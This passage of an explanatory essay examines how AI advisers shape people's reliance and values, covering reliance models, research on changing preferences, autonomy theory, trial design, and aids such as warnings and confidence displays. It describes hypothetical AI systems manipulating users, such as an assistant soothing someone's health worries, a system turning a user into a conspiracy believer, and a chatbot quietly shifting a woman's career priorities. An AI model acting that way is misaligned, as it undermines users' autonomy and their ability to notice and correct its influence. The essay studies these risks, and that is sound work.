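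Other results show little continuing growth. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people with the flattering chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. The gap between those two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than for people with a neutral chatbot, but this difference appeared early and persisted. Cheng and colleagues analysed messages from what seems to be the same trial and found no significant difference in how fast requests for verdicts grew across flattering, challenging and balanced chatbots. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes an experiment in which five weeks of assigned social and emotional AI use increased people's attachment to the AI but not their self-reported dependency.

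An early rise followed by a plateau is compatible with Oberman's rule. In the illustration above, reliance closes half the gap to its final level in about five rounds. The results fit less well with a slow climb towards near-total reliance. However, none of these studies measured the share of behaviour that followed advice, and people may be poor judges of their own dependency.

### What the model leaves out

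Oberman calls the update rule "deliberately a caricature". One simplification is that the quality of the advice never affects reliance. This suits a worst-case analysis, but it conflicts with the driving example, in which the driver stops checking because the directions are usually right.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a learner who delegates more tasks to an AI when it does better than the learner would alone, and fewer when it does worse. The learner's skill improves with practice and declines with delegation. Depending on where they start, learners end up either highly skilled and delegating almost nothing, or unskilled and delegating almost everything.

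Suppose the learner and the AI both start at 0.5 on a skill scale from 0 to 1. With the paper's default settings, the learner eventually loses the skill if they begin by delegating more than a third of their tasks, and masters it if they begin with less. If the AI's skill is 0.8 instead, this threshold falls to a ninth or lower. Better AI can therefore improve results at first while making eventual skill loss more likely.

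This model is also biased, because it assumes that enough practice makes any learner better than the AI. If the AI stayed better than the person could ever become, delegating might still give better results, even though the person would lose the skill. Oberman's model, by contrast, keeps unaided skill fixed, so it omits the kind of skill loss that researchers have looked for in clinicians.

Oberman also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan. A driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. The physicians who adjusted a poor sepsis recommendation seem to have done something similar. People with this ability can guarantee themselves at least as much as the model predicts, and possibly more. Oberman hasn't established whether their guarantee falls steadily as reliance grows.

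A single number also can't represent someone who follows an assistant's directions without question but ignores its views on marriage. And people influence one another. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a community in which people check AI output less when they see others accept it unchecked, because not checking comes to feel normal.

### Whose wishes count when advice changes them

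The model assumes that the person's goals never change, which is its largest omission for the question of autonomy. Oberman leaves changing goals to future work. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) predict that people who depend heavily on AI may come to prefer being dependent, though this theory has no direct evidence. If they are right, asking such people whether they are satisfied wouldn't reveal a problem.

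Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine this difficulty in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Developers usually try to make AI do what people want, and assume those wants are fixed. If the AI's behaviour changes what a person wants, someone has to decide whether to judge the AI by the person's earlier or later wishes.

In one example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might do best by soothing her health worries until she eats badly without guilt. She would then be satisfied, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

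Another example puts numbers on the conflict. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates them at +100. Suppose an AI shows him conspiracy theories for ten rounds, and that doing nothing would count as zero:

| Whose wishes count | Total score |
|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 |
| Bob's in each round | +800 |
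| Bob's at the end | +1,000 |

An AI that maximised either of the last two scores would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues liken the last row to the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings, because people rate an answer after it has had a chance to influence them. If the woman with the job offer comes to care more about salary during a conversation and then gives it a thumbs up, her rating reflects her new priorities.

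A person's earlier wishes can be a poor guide, even though they seem like the right standard in Bob's case. A therapy chatbot that served only a client's original wishes might reinforce unhealthy ways of thinking that the client would later have questioned. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) notes that people's later moral judgements may be better considered than their earlier ones. Following earlier wishes also doesn't always prevent influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep him in that life, however miserable he was.

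The scores alone can't show which influence is acceptable. Suppose Bob's numbers described a boy who hates his first violin lesson and then comes to love playing. The arithmetic would be the same, but many people would be glad that someone had encouraged him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a flaw in each. One uses the wishes the person would have had without the AI, which loses the chance for the AI to help them develop better ones. The most cautious standard lets the AI act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off, by that version's own wishes, as if the AI had done nothing. This protects Bob, but it can leave the AI unable to do anything useful when the versions of him disagree. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a perfect rule.

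They also show that having an AI plan less far ahead, as Oberman's short sessions do, doesn't remove every incentive to influence people. A recommender that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, even though clickbait makes users trust its recommendations less. One that plans further ahead may avoid clickbait because it accounts for the lost trust. A short horizon can therefore remove the incentive to build reliance over many rounds but still encourage influence that brings an immediate reward.

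A more recent proposal, *Constructive Alignment* (2026), would limit how far and how fast an AI may shift someone's preferences from how those preferences would have developed under a chosen baseline. This could prevent a sudden large change without forbidding all influence. But nobody can observe how the woman with the job offer would have changed if she had never used the chatbot. Researchers can estimate an average effect by comparing groups of people, but the average may hide large changes in some individuals.

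## How to tell an unwanted change of values from an ordinary one

Philosophers of autonomy have proposed several tests that could separate a loss like Bob's from a change like the boy's new love of the violin. One is whether the person now endorses the value, another is whether they would keep it if they knew how they acquired it, and a third is whether they could find out that it had changed.

Suppose the woman with the job offer had talked to a chatbot about her work every week for a year before the offer. In January she wanted interesting work near her parents. The chatbot gave her accurate information and never told her what to value, but it usually brought up pay and promotion first. By December she wanted to run a department and cared less about living near her parents, and she hadn't noticed the change.

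### Endorsing the value now

The test of present endorsement comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have desires and also preferences about which ones they act on. Frankfurt compares two drug addicts who both always give in. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to stay off the drug, so he takes the drug against his will. The other never considers which desire he wants to act on.

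Frankfurt also describes a man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. The woman is like this man if she is glad of her ambition and wants it to guide her decisions. If she keeps applying for promotions while wishing she didn't care about them, she is more like the addict who hates his addiction.

Frankfurt was writing about free will, but philosophers have since adopted his account as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Its weakness for identifying unwanted changes of values is that the source of a person's endorsement of a desire doesn't matter. Frankfurt accepts that people may form preferences about their own desires capriciously.

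In 1976, Gerald Dworkin added the restriction that endorsement doesn't count if others have influenced it so decisively that we wouldn't think of it as the person's own choice (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*). By 1988 he no longer required endorsement, only the ability to change one's preferences after reflecting on them freely. The woman would meet this later requirement if she could give up her ambition after deciding against it, even if she never actually reflects on it.

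### Accepting how the value arose

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, John Christman replies that a mere capacity to reflect is too weak a requirement, because someone might never use it and so keep acting on traits she would reject if she did. He holds that a person isn't autonomous with respect to a trait if learning how she acquired it would make her disavow it. His example is a revolutionary devoted to her cause only because someone kidnapped and tortured her, which she has forgotten.

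A person disavows a trait when she feels constricted by it, as though by an outside force, and wants to get rid of it. Regret alone is not enough. The test also concerns her attitude to the trait in light of its history, not just her attitude to the history. The woman would pass if she read through a year of conversations and resented how often the chatbot turned to promotion, but still thought that ambition suited her. If she instead felt that the ambition had never been hers and wanted her old priorities back, she would fail, even though she had endorsed the ambition until she read the conversations.

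Christman's original 1991 version of the test could give a different result. Its main condition, as Mele (1993) quotes it in *History and Personal Autonomy*, is that the person did not resist the development of the desire, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. In March the woman might have told the chatbot to stop talking about promotion, in which case she would fail this version. She would still pass the later version if she read the same conversations in December and was glad that the chatbot hadn't stopped.

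### Being able to find out

Buijsman and colleagues rely on a more basic condition. The person must in principle be able to become aware of the change and compare it with her practical identity, the central commitments that shape how she sees the world, deliberates and acts. They present this as a minimum, so meeting it doesn't prove that the new value is authentic.

The woman meets the condition if she can reread her old conversations or ask a friend what she used to want. But Buijsman and colleagues also argue that people can't endorse such changes because they are unaware of them, and being unaware is different from being unable to become aware. Many people who donated their chat histories to researchers were surprised by how they had been using the chatbot, but understood it once they saw the figures. Hardly any change would fail the condition if any possible way of finding out were enough.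 Requiring the person to have actually noticed would be too strict, because most ordinary changes would fail as well. A sensible reading is that she must be able to find out with reasonable effort.

The tests can disagree about the same woman, depending on what else is true of her in December:

| Her situation | Endorses the ambition now | Would keep it if she knew its history | Could find out that it grew |
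|---|---|---|---|
| She wishes she cared less about promotion | no | no | yes |
| She is glad of her ambition and would still be glad after reading the conversations | yes | yes | yes |
| She is glad of it but would reject it after reading them | yes | no | yes |
| She would still be glad, but no record exists and nobody remembers | yes | yes | no |

The hardest case is a woman who would accept the change but can't learn of it. Nothing seems wrong with her ambition itself, so Christman's answer is more convincing as a judgment of the value. But she is vulnerable, because she couldn't have corrected the change if it had been one she would reject. That vulnerability is a better reason to care about awareness than the idea that every unnoticed change is inauthentic.

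### Upbringing, improvement and adaptive preferences

Parents and schools shape people's values long before they can notice it, yet few would say that this leaves everyone without values of their own. This counts against the claim that unnoticed influence is always a loss, but not against Christman's view or the awareness condition. According to Christman, someone can think her upbringing was too restrictive and still accept the person she became. The awareness condition also allows for upbringing, since adults can learn about their childhoods.

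A chatbot's influence differs in degree from a parent's. The woman already had a clear priority in January, while a small child has few settled values to lose. Grown children can usually say what their parents cared about and compare them with other people's parents. A chatbot's emphasis is harder to see because it is spread over many private conversations. Buijsman and colleagues expect users from non-Western cultures to be more likely to absorb values that conflict with their practical identities, because chatbots' output tilts toward Western values.

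Unnoticed changes can also be improvements. A man who often quarrels with his sister might become more patient after a year of talking to a patient chatbot, without ever realising it. He would probably be pleased to find out, so he passes Christman's test. Some philosophers would also count the improvement itself as evidence that he is autonomous. *Autonomy, ethical* (Reath, 1998) describes the view that autonomous people must be able to revise their values in light of objective standards, so clearly harmful or immoral values suggest a lack of autonomy.

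That view is little help in the woman's case, because reasonable people disagree about whether a career or living near one's parents should come first. It also makes a person's autonomy depend on whether the theorist approves of how she lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar complaint about theories that require people to be free of others' authority. It is clearer to ask separately whether a change is good for someone and whether it is her own, since a change can be good for her without being her own.

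The most difficult objection is that the change itself may lead a person to approve of it. Philosophers call preferences "adaptive" when people form them, without realising it, in response to having few options, like the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The woman hasn't lost any options, but her approval raises the same problem. Ambitious people tend to think well of ambition, and the chatbot may have helped to form the standards by which she judges hers in December.

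Christman tries to prevent this by requiring that nothing has distorted the reflection so badly that its result was guaranteed. His examples include drugs, torture, intimidation and an education that leaves little chance to ask questions. A year of advice that put careers first is much milder than any of these. The woman can still think about her parents and reach a different conclusion, so she would probably pass his test. Adding another level of reflection doesn't help, because she would need to check that level for the same influence, and then every level after it.

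Asking her in January and again in December whether she would accept the change gives a partial answer. The change is a loss if she would reject it both times, and there is little reason to call it one if she would accept it both times. If she would accept it only in December, much depends on her reasons. She may have led a project in the summer and found that she loved it. That is evidence from outside the conversations, though it isn't conclusive, because the chatbot may have encouraged her to take on the project. Her approval counts for less if she can only repeat points that the chatbot made.

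### Why change is hard to measure

All of this assumes that the chatbot caused the change. She might have become more ambitious anyway, because of a new manager or a friend's promotion. Her own account isn't enough to establish the cause, because people can miss what has influenced them. They can also misread what they value now. Christman's example is Jude in Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, who tells himself that he feels only a friend's concern for his cousin Sue, although his jealousy and cold sweats show that he loves her.

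Asking about a commitment can also disturb it. Christman describes someone who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her relationship. Even if she has decided to stay, the announcement may shake both partners. Similarly, a researcher who asks someone every month how much she values her parents may change the answer.

Answers also vary when nobody is trying to change them. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate seven research ideas in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Six ideas in each round came from an AI system. The seventh was written by a human and based on a recent paper in the researcher's field. It was the same in both rounds, but the participants didn't know it would return.

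On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). The title's claim of drift is therefore a little strong, and the clearer finding is that individuals were inconsistent. Reliability was 0.59 on a scale where 1 means that everyone gives the same rating twice. The typical error in a single rating was 1.585 points, and the difference between two ratings contains two such errors. A change in one person's rating is therefore distinguishable from noise, at the usual 95% level, only if it is larger than

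1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points.

An average is much more precise than one person's ratings, so across 63 people the threshold falls to about 4.4/√63, or 0.55 points. Researchers could therefore show that a chatbot had shifted a group's average by one point even though hardly any member could tell from her own answers that she had changed. This is a practical problem for the awareness condition, because a person may need more than her own ratings to learn that she has changed.

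The researchers in the study did not significantly change the relative importance they gave to criteria such as originality and clarity. These weights are the study's closest measure of value priorities, so people's verdicts may vary more than the priorities behind them. However, a study of 63 people could miss a modest change. The participants also read AI-written ideas in both rounds, so the study can't show how much people vary without exposure to AI.

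The repeated idea also kept Zhang, Wang and Chen from mistaking a shift in people's ratings for an improvement in the AI system's ideas. Between the rounds, they tuned the system to the first set of ratings, and its new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones. The repeated idea's score rose even more, although the idea itself had not changed. Once they subtracted each person's change on that idea, the apparent improvement disappeared.

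The same answer can also come to mean something else. In January the woman may rate success as very important and mean doing her job well. If she gives the same rating in December but means having a senior title, her values will have changed without changing her score. She might even rate herself as less ambitious than before if she now compares herself with ambitious colleagues. Zhang, Wang and Chen suggest that their participants may have understood the rating criteria better the second time. Participants' agreement with their own earlier ratings also varied widely by criterion. It was 0.60 for originality but only 0.28 for clarity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

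### What goes wrong over a year

Longer studies have further problems. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with AI characters, and managed to survey 439 of them (37.1%) again about a year later. People who were using chatbots more intensively and personally by then spent less time with others in person and reported lower well-being.

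These people had chosen to use the chatbots, and the researchers measured their later use, social contact and well-being in the same survey. Chatbots may have replaced social contact, or people with little social contact may have turned to chatbots. The same problem would arise if researchers compared the ambitions of people who do and don't ask chatbots for career advice, because ambitious people probably ask for it more.

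The people who returned also differed from those who didn't. People with higher well-being were less likely to return, and so were heavier users, so the study lost many of the people a chatbot had the most opportunity to influence. Most of the dropouts had simply left the website where the researchers had recruited them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had measured, but no adjustment can fully correct for unmeasured ones.

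The researchers also changed a question between surveys. The first survey made people choose a single main use for the chatbots, and the second let them rate several uses separately, so the answers aren't directly comparable. The researchers also couldn't see whether the company had altered its models during the year, so a shift in someone's values in month eight might have come from eight months of use or from a new version of the chatbot.

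### Separating passing effects from lasting ones

Researchers can mistake a temporary effect for a lasting one even in a randomized trial. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. They define four effects for decisions such as diagnoses, and the same comparisons would work for values.

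Suppose researchers measure ambition on a ten-point scale at the end of a year. People who never used the chatbot average 5.0, and people who first use it that day average 5.4. People who used it all year average 5.6 if they still have access to it and 5.1 if they have just lost access.

| Effect | Comparison | Size here |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | first use today, against never | 0.4 |
| Habituation | use all year, against first use today | 0.2 |
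| Global | use all year, against never | 0.6 |
| Skilling | use all year and then none, against never | 0.1 |

The immediate and habituation effects always add up to the global effect. A trial that compared only constant users with non-users would show a difference of 0.6, which might be mistaken for a change of values, although only 0.1 remains after the chatbot is removed. The shift in value priorities that faded after one more task suggests this mistake would be easy to make.

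Some trials randomize whether a person gets help with each decision. These can mislead in the same way as the colonoscopy trials in which doctors worked both with and without AI. Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning some people to have the algorithm throughout, some to never have it, and others to start or stop at different times. The late starters show the immediate effect at each stage, and those who stop show how much of the effect remains without the algorithm.

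Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays the same throughout, which is seldom true of commercial chatbots. Staggering participants' start dates would still give researchers some sign of an update. If people who start in July react differently on their first day than people who started in January did on theirs, habituation can't be the reason, but a change in the chatbot or in outside circumstances could be.

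### How many people a trial needs

Lasting effects are probably small, and small effects need large samples. With two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* is about

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*² ≈ 15.7/*d*².

For *d* = 0.4, close to the immediate shift in value priorities, this gives about 100 people per group. If only a quarter of the shift lasted, *d* would be 0.1 and each group would need about 1,600 people. If only 37.1% of participants stayed, as in the Character.AI study, researchers would have to enrol over 4,300 per group (1,600/0.371).

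Measuring everyone's values at the start reduces this number, because researchers can then account for existing differences. If first and last scores correlate at ρ, the required sample is multiplied by 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.6, similar to the reliability of the scientists' ratings, about 1,020 people per group would have to finish and about 2,800 to enrol.

A larger sample doesn't remove the bias from uneven dropout. Suppose the chatbot has no effect, but a tenth of its users leave the trial, and those who leave are half a standard deviation less ambitious than their group's average. The remaining users' average rises by 0.1 × 0.5/0.9, or about 0.06 standard deviations, which is more than half the effect the researchers are looking for.

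### A trial that could detect lasting change

Researchers could give everyone a chatbot and randomly assign which considerations it raises first, since they can hardly forbid thousands of people to use chatbots for a year. The Greenfields trial randomly assigned its agent's preferences in much the same way. One version would raise career first and another family, with equally accurate information. If each version moved people by 0.1 standard deviations in opposite directions, the groups would differ by 0.2. About 400 people per group would then have to finish the study, so fewer than 1,100 per group would have to enrol even if only 37% stayed to the end.

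This comparison would show whether a steady emphasis can change values, but not how ordinary chatbots affect them. Measuring that would require one group given a chatbot with no assigned emphasis, another given no chatbot, and probably more participants. Participants would also use other chatbots in their own time, which would make the groups more alike.

The researchers would keep the same version of the model throughout, or at least record every update. Some participants would start late and others would stop early. Everyone would lose access to the model about a month before the final measurement, so that temporary effects had time to fade. To reduce dropout, the researchers would collect contact details that didn't depend on a recruitment website.

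Each questionnaire would repeat the same dilemmas, on subjects the chatbot had never discussed. Participants would also explain what they meant by words such as "success", so that researchers could notice when the meaning changed. Because people can misjudge their own values, the trial would also need to track behaviour, such as which jobs participants applied for and how often they visited their families.

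Before the trial, participants would agree to use a chatbot with an undisclosed emphasis and write down which changes in their priorities they would and would not welcome. After the final measurement, the researchers would tell participants which version they had used, show them their old answers and conversations, and ask whether they wanted to keep their new priorities. Comparing the groups' averages would show whether the chatbot had changed people's values. Participants' statements from before and after the trial would show how many objected, although no participant could be sure that her own change came from the chatbot.

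## What helps people notice and correct the influence

To correct an AI adviser's influence, a person first needs a sign that something may be wrong and the ability to interpret it. They also need something independent of the AI to check against, such as a document, a second opinion or their own earlier judgement, and enough freedom to act on what they find. Most aids provide only one or two of these.

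Doctors who use NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient asking for opioid painkillers might be addicted, can lack both a clear signal that a prediction is wrong and the freedom to act on it. As Buijsman and colleagues describe it, the system screens a patient's whole history of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet, and doesn't take account of who the medication was for. If the software highlighted prescriptions from vets, a doctor could easily spot the possible error and check it by talking to the patient. But doctors who prescribe more than the system advises are labelled overprescribers, and may lose their licence or face prosecution. A doctor who has correctly spotted the error might therefore still refuse to prescribe the painkillers.

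### Warnings about a particular answer

The highlighted vet's prescription would be a defeater, a piece of information that gives the user reason to doubt a particular answer. It would direct the user to the evidence the system misread. Other defeaters show that the system may be unreliable in a particular case. For example, software can already detect inputs that are very different from an AI's training data, where errors are more likely, and it could warn the user.

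How much a warning helps depends on what the user can do next. Suppose again that an adviser is right 90% of the time and a user is right 70% of the time, independently of the adviser. A warning appears on 60% of the adviser's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. It therefore appears on 15% of all answers, and 40% of those are wrong. The user does best by following the adviser when there is no warning and using their own judgement when there is one. They are then right 0.81 + 0.15 × 0.70 = 91.5% of the time, only slightly more than the 90% they would get by always following the adviser.

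If the user could look up the correct answer whenever a warning appeared, they would be right 96% of the time. The woman with the job offer could do this for her contract by asking a lawyer to read the clause. The other 4% are errors that come without a warning, and users may check answers that have no warning even less once they expect to be warned.

Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that defeaters work. A warning about unusual inputs would also miss errors on ordinary ones, and the woman's contract may have been standard.

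### General warnings and dislike of AI

Chatbots often carry a general notice that AI can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fuller warnings work better for people who look up health information. One group of the 500 participants saw only the usual notice. The others first read a series of cards about the risks of language models. Some cards were specific to health, and some explained which properties of the models cause the risks. Everyone then viewed the same five example conversations, on diabetes, depressive feelings, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating.

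The cards lowered trust in AI for health information (*d* = −0.45), so a random person who had read them had about a 62% chance of trusting it less than a random person who hadn't. Health-specific cards lowered trust further. Overall, the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI, although the researchers had predicted they would. They did make people who scored higher on a two-question test of AI knowledge more confident, but they made those who least enjoyed analytical thinking less confident.

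The people who understood language models least had trusted them most, and the cards reduced their trust the most. This is probably an improvement, but Zhou and colleagues measured how people felt about relying on AI, not whether they relied on it in the right cases.

Distrust of AI may not make people less open to its influence. Some people prefer human advisers to AI, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* describes this preference as a potential obstacle to people using AI's help with their investments. But Kappes and colleagues reported in November 2026 that people who disliked AI were influenced by it as much as by humans. Someone who says she would never listen to a chatbot may therefore be as open to its influence as anyone else once she has read its answer. A specific warning may help more than a long-standing dislike. In Vicente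 and Matute's experiments with tissue samples, telling people how often the AI was wrong reduced copying.

Attitudes towards AI seem to have mattered more in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026). Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* reports that participants with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones, but only if their guidance came from AI and not from humans. Both findings could be right, because Kappes and colleagues measured how much advice moves people, while Pearson and colleagues measured how well people told the two kinds of face apart. Advice could move people who like AI and people who dislike it equally far on average, and the two groups could still differ in how well they judge when to follow it.

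### Stated confidence

Showing users the AI's confidence in each answer can help if that confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, as Li and Steyvers found in their study with coloured dots. Chatbots' confidence is often less informative, and users have to apply it to a whole paragraph of claims.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of showing a chatbot's uncertainty. The 192 participants, none of whom had a medical job, answered eight hard medical questions. For each question they saw a fixed answer from GPT-4o-mini, and half of these answers were wrong. One group also saw a bar with a single uncertainty score, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw the uncertain words highlighted in red. A fourth group saw no uncertainty information. Everyone could follow links in the answers or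 search the web.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67% | 4.25 | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 66% | 4.09 | 62% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 67% | 3.96 | 65% |
| Highlighted words | 73% | 4.16 | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, but highlighting made people agree with the AI more. They overrode it less often (*c* rose from about 0.5 without any display to 0.7 with highlighting) without becoming clearly more selective (*d′* was about 0.9 without any display and 1.0 with highlighting). One reason may be that the highlighting showed how likely the model had been to choose each word, which can be low just because a synonym would also fit, and high even when the claim is false.

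The scores for reasoning steps had another unwanted effect: people checked other sources less often. Those who saw the scores clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. If so, people replaced an independent check with the AI's assessment of itself, although they also became less confident in their own answers.

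The researchers deliberately used the often overconfident scores that current models produce, so more accurate scores might have worked better. But even an accurate score doesn't give users the right answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which people sensibly followed high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions didn't improve, because they also struggled with the cases the AI was unsure about.

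According to the same summary, hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, again without making them more accurate. Acceptance depended more on the accuracy people had observed than on the AI's stated confidence. That fits the improvement among Shaw and Nave's participants who were paid and immediately told whether they had been right, though such feedback isn't available for many real decisions.

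### Explanations and reasons

Explanations of AI advice often make people more confident without making them more accurate, although they could help by giving users an argument to compare with what they know. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction, and finally saw an explanation of it. Their accuracy rose substantially after they saw the prediction, to 49.8%, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their average confidence hardly changed after the prediction but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

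*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports no such rise. About 200 people each got an explanation of the AI's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or no explanation. The groups' average confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.70, 5.78 and 5.78 respectively, and they didn't differ in how much they said they relied on the AI. Participants were slightly more confident when the advice was right than when it was wrong, but the group without explanations showed a similar gap, so the explanations aren't needed to account for it.

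Both results are consistent with Buijsman and colleagues, who read the earlier research as showing that current explanation techniques don't help people reject wrong outputs or predict what a system will do next. The content of an explanation may make a difference. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites evidence that people decide better when to rely on AI if an explanation shows where and why the AI might fail. In its own experiment with question-answering teams, the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched answers, but the quality of the explanation changed this considerably.

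On questions without a right answer, users can still compare the adviser's reasons with their own. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied whether people want this. They measured the values of 121 people with a short version of Schwartz's questionnaire and gave them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. For someone who valued caring for others more than achievement, the advisers would have argued as follows:

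| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shares decision and reasons | go to the party | being there shows that you care |
| Shares only the decision | go to the party | it helps your reputation |
| Shares only the reasons | stay home | a lasting friendship doesn't require you to overextend yourself |

When participants chose which adviser they would ask about a similar decision, 40% of their choices went to the one that agreed with their reasons but not their decision, 31% to the one that agreed with both, and 29% to the one that agreed with only their decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative that starts from what they care about. The result is encouraging because it suggests people don't always want an adviser to agree with them.

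However, the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking what they would do. Some participants who valued friendship may still have thought staying home was right and chosen the adviser that agreed with them. The study also didn't test whether reading the reasons helped anyone spot bad advice or reconsider a decision.

Shared reasons can also mislead people. In one of the study's examples, a parent who wants more time with the children is offered a promotion. An adviser can recommend the promotion by arguing that the extra money is a way to care for them. Similarly, a chatbot could tell the woman with the job offer that a higher salary would pay for her parents' care. Because she already values caring for her parents, she might be less likely to notice that they would rather have her nearby.

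Participants became more cautious as the advisers' role grew. They rejected all three advisers in 12% of cases when they only wanted advice, 27% when an adviser would draft a message for them, and 38% when it would act for them. The drafting figure is harder to compare because those tasks were different. People with stronger value priorities were more likely to turn down advice and drafts.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

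People who reach their own judgement first can compare the advice with it. In Berger and colleagues' data, such people resisted both correct and incorrect advice, which may be because they were confident in their first answers. In the experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people's odds of switching to a conflicting AI recommendation were about 42% lower for each additional point of confidence in their first answer. Confidence therefore protects people from bad advice when their first answer is right, but makes them harder to correct when it is wrong.

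Deciding before consulting the AI probably helps most if people also write down how sure they are and what evidence would change their mind. They could then check whether the AI gave them that evidence or only a fluent argument. This is an inference that none of these studies tested.

Forming a judgement first also protects people less when both options are defensible. In the Greenfields trial, analysts who had already taken a side usually still switched when the agent disagreed. Writing down their first view might not have stopped them, but it would have left a record of what they thought before the agent disagreed.

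### Signals that say where to look

An adviser can also point out which decisions need care and leave people to make them. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, writing for the business schools Wharton and INSEAD, describe an experiment with about 300 chess players, 36 of them with master titles, from 55 countries. In some games, the AI showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only marked such moments as important. In the rest, players had no help.

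Players did best on the current move when the AI showed them the best move, but on later moves they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. When the AI only signaled that there was a right move to find, the immediate improvement was smaller, but players also did better on later moves. Both kinds of help were better than none. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of a recommended move from the signal alone. Weaker players benefited less, presumably because they often couldn't find the right move even when they knew there was one.

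Poulidis and colleagues think the recommended moves interrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort. The position on the board may also be part of the explanation, because a very strong move can begin a plan that the player doesn't understand and then has to continue alone. Someone who uses a chatbot's opening argument in a negotiation and can't answer the reply would have a similar problem.

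The chess program could tell very reliably which moments were critical, which most advisers can't do. A chatbot that marked the wrong clause of a contract would draw attention away from the one that mattered. People also need time to act on a marking, and Poulidis and colleagues note that a pilot about to collide with another aircraft needs an instruction instead. Less directive advice also didn't help the physicians in the sepsis experiment, although some of them saw a list of treatments to avoid, which is different from a signal that a case deserves a second look.

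### Separate roles and practice without AI

Buijsman and colleagues argue that many problems begin when a person's main job is to correct an AI that is doing the same task. The more drivers trust a self-driving car, the longer they take to react when they have to take over. In one study they cite, consultants who had a language model write the first draft of a report solved problems 23% less well than consultants who wrote it themselves. By contrast, drivers did not become slower to react when the car only nudged the steering wheel and accelerator pedal, because they were still driving.

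A person and an AI can also work without seeing each other's answers. In a Swedish study by Dembrower and colleagues (2023), one radiologist and an AI system independently screened mammograms that two radiologists would normally have read, and either could flag a scan for further assessment. According to Buijsman and colleagues, this approach detected more cancers and saved a lot of work. The radiologist didn't see the AI's answer while reading the scan, so it couldn't bias the reading. The radiologist also kept practising the whole task.

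Independence is valuable because the radiologist and the AI can each catch cancers the other misses. Suppose each detects 75% of cancers, and their misses are unrelated. Together they detect 1 − 0.25² ≈ 94%. False alarms also add up. If each wrongly flags 3% of healthy women, together they flag about 6%, and somebody has to decide which of these to follow up. The gain in detection would be smaller if the radiologist and the AI tended to miss the same tumours.

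Giving the AI and the person separate roles works for screening because a biopsy can settle the question later. In personal decisions, having the AI collect facts while the person decides how much they matter can protect the person's skills without protecting their values. The chatbot that made the woman more ambitious over a year kept to this division, but it still influenced her through what it brought up first.

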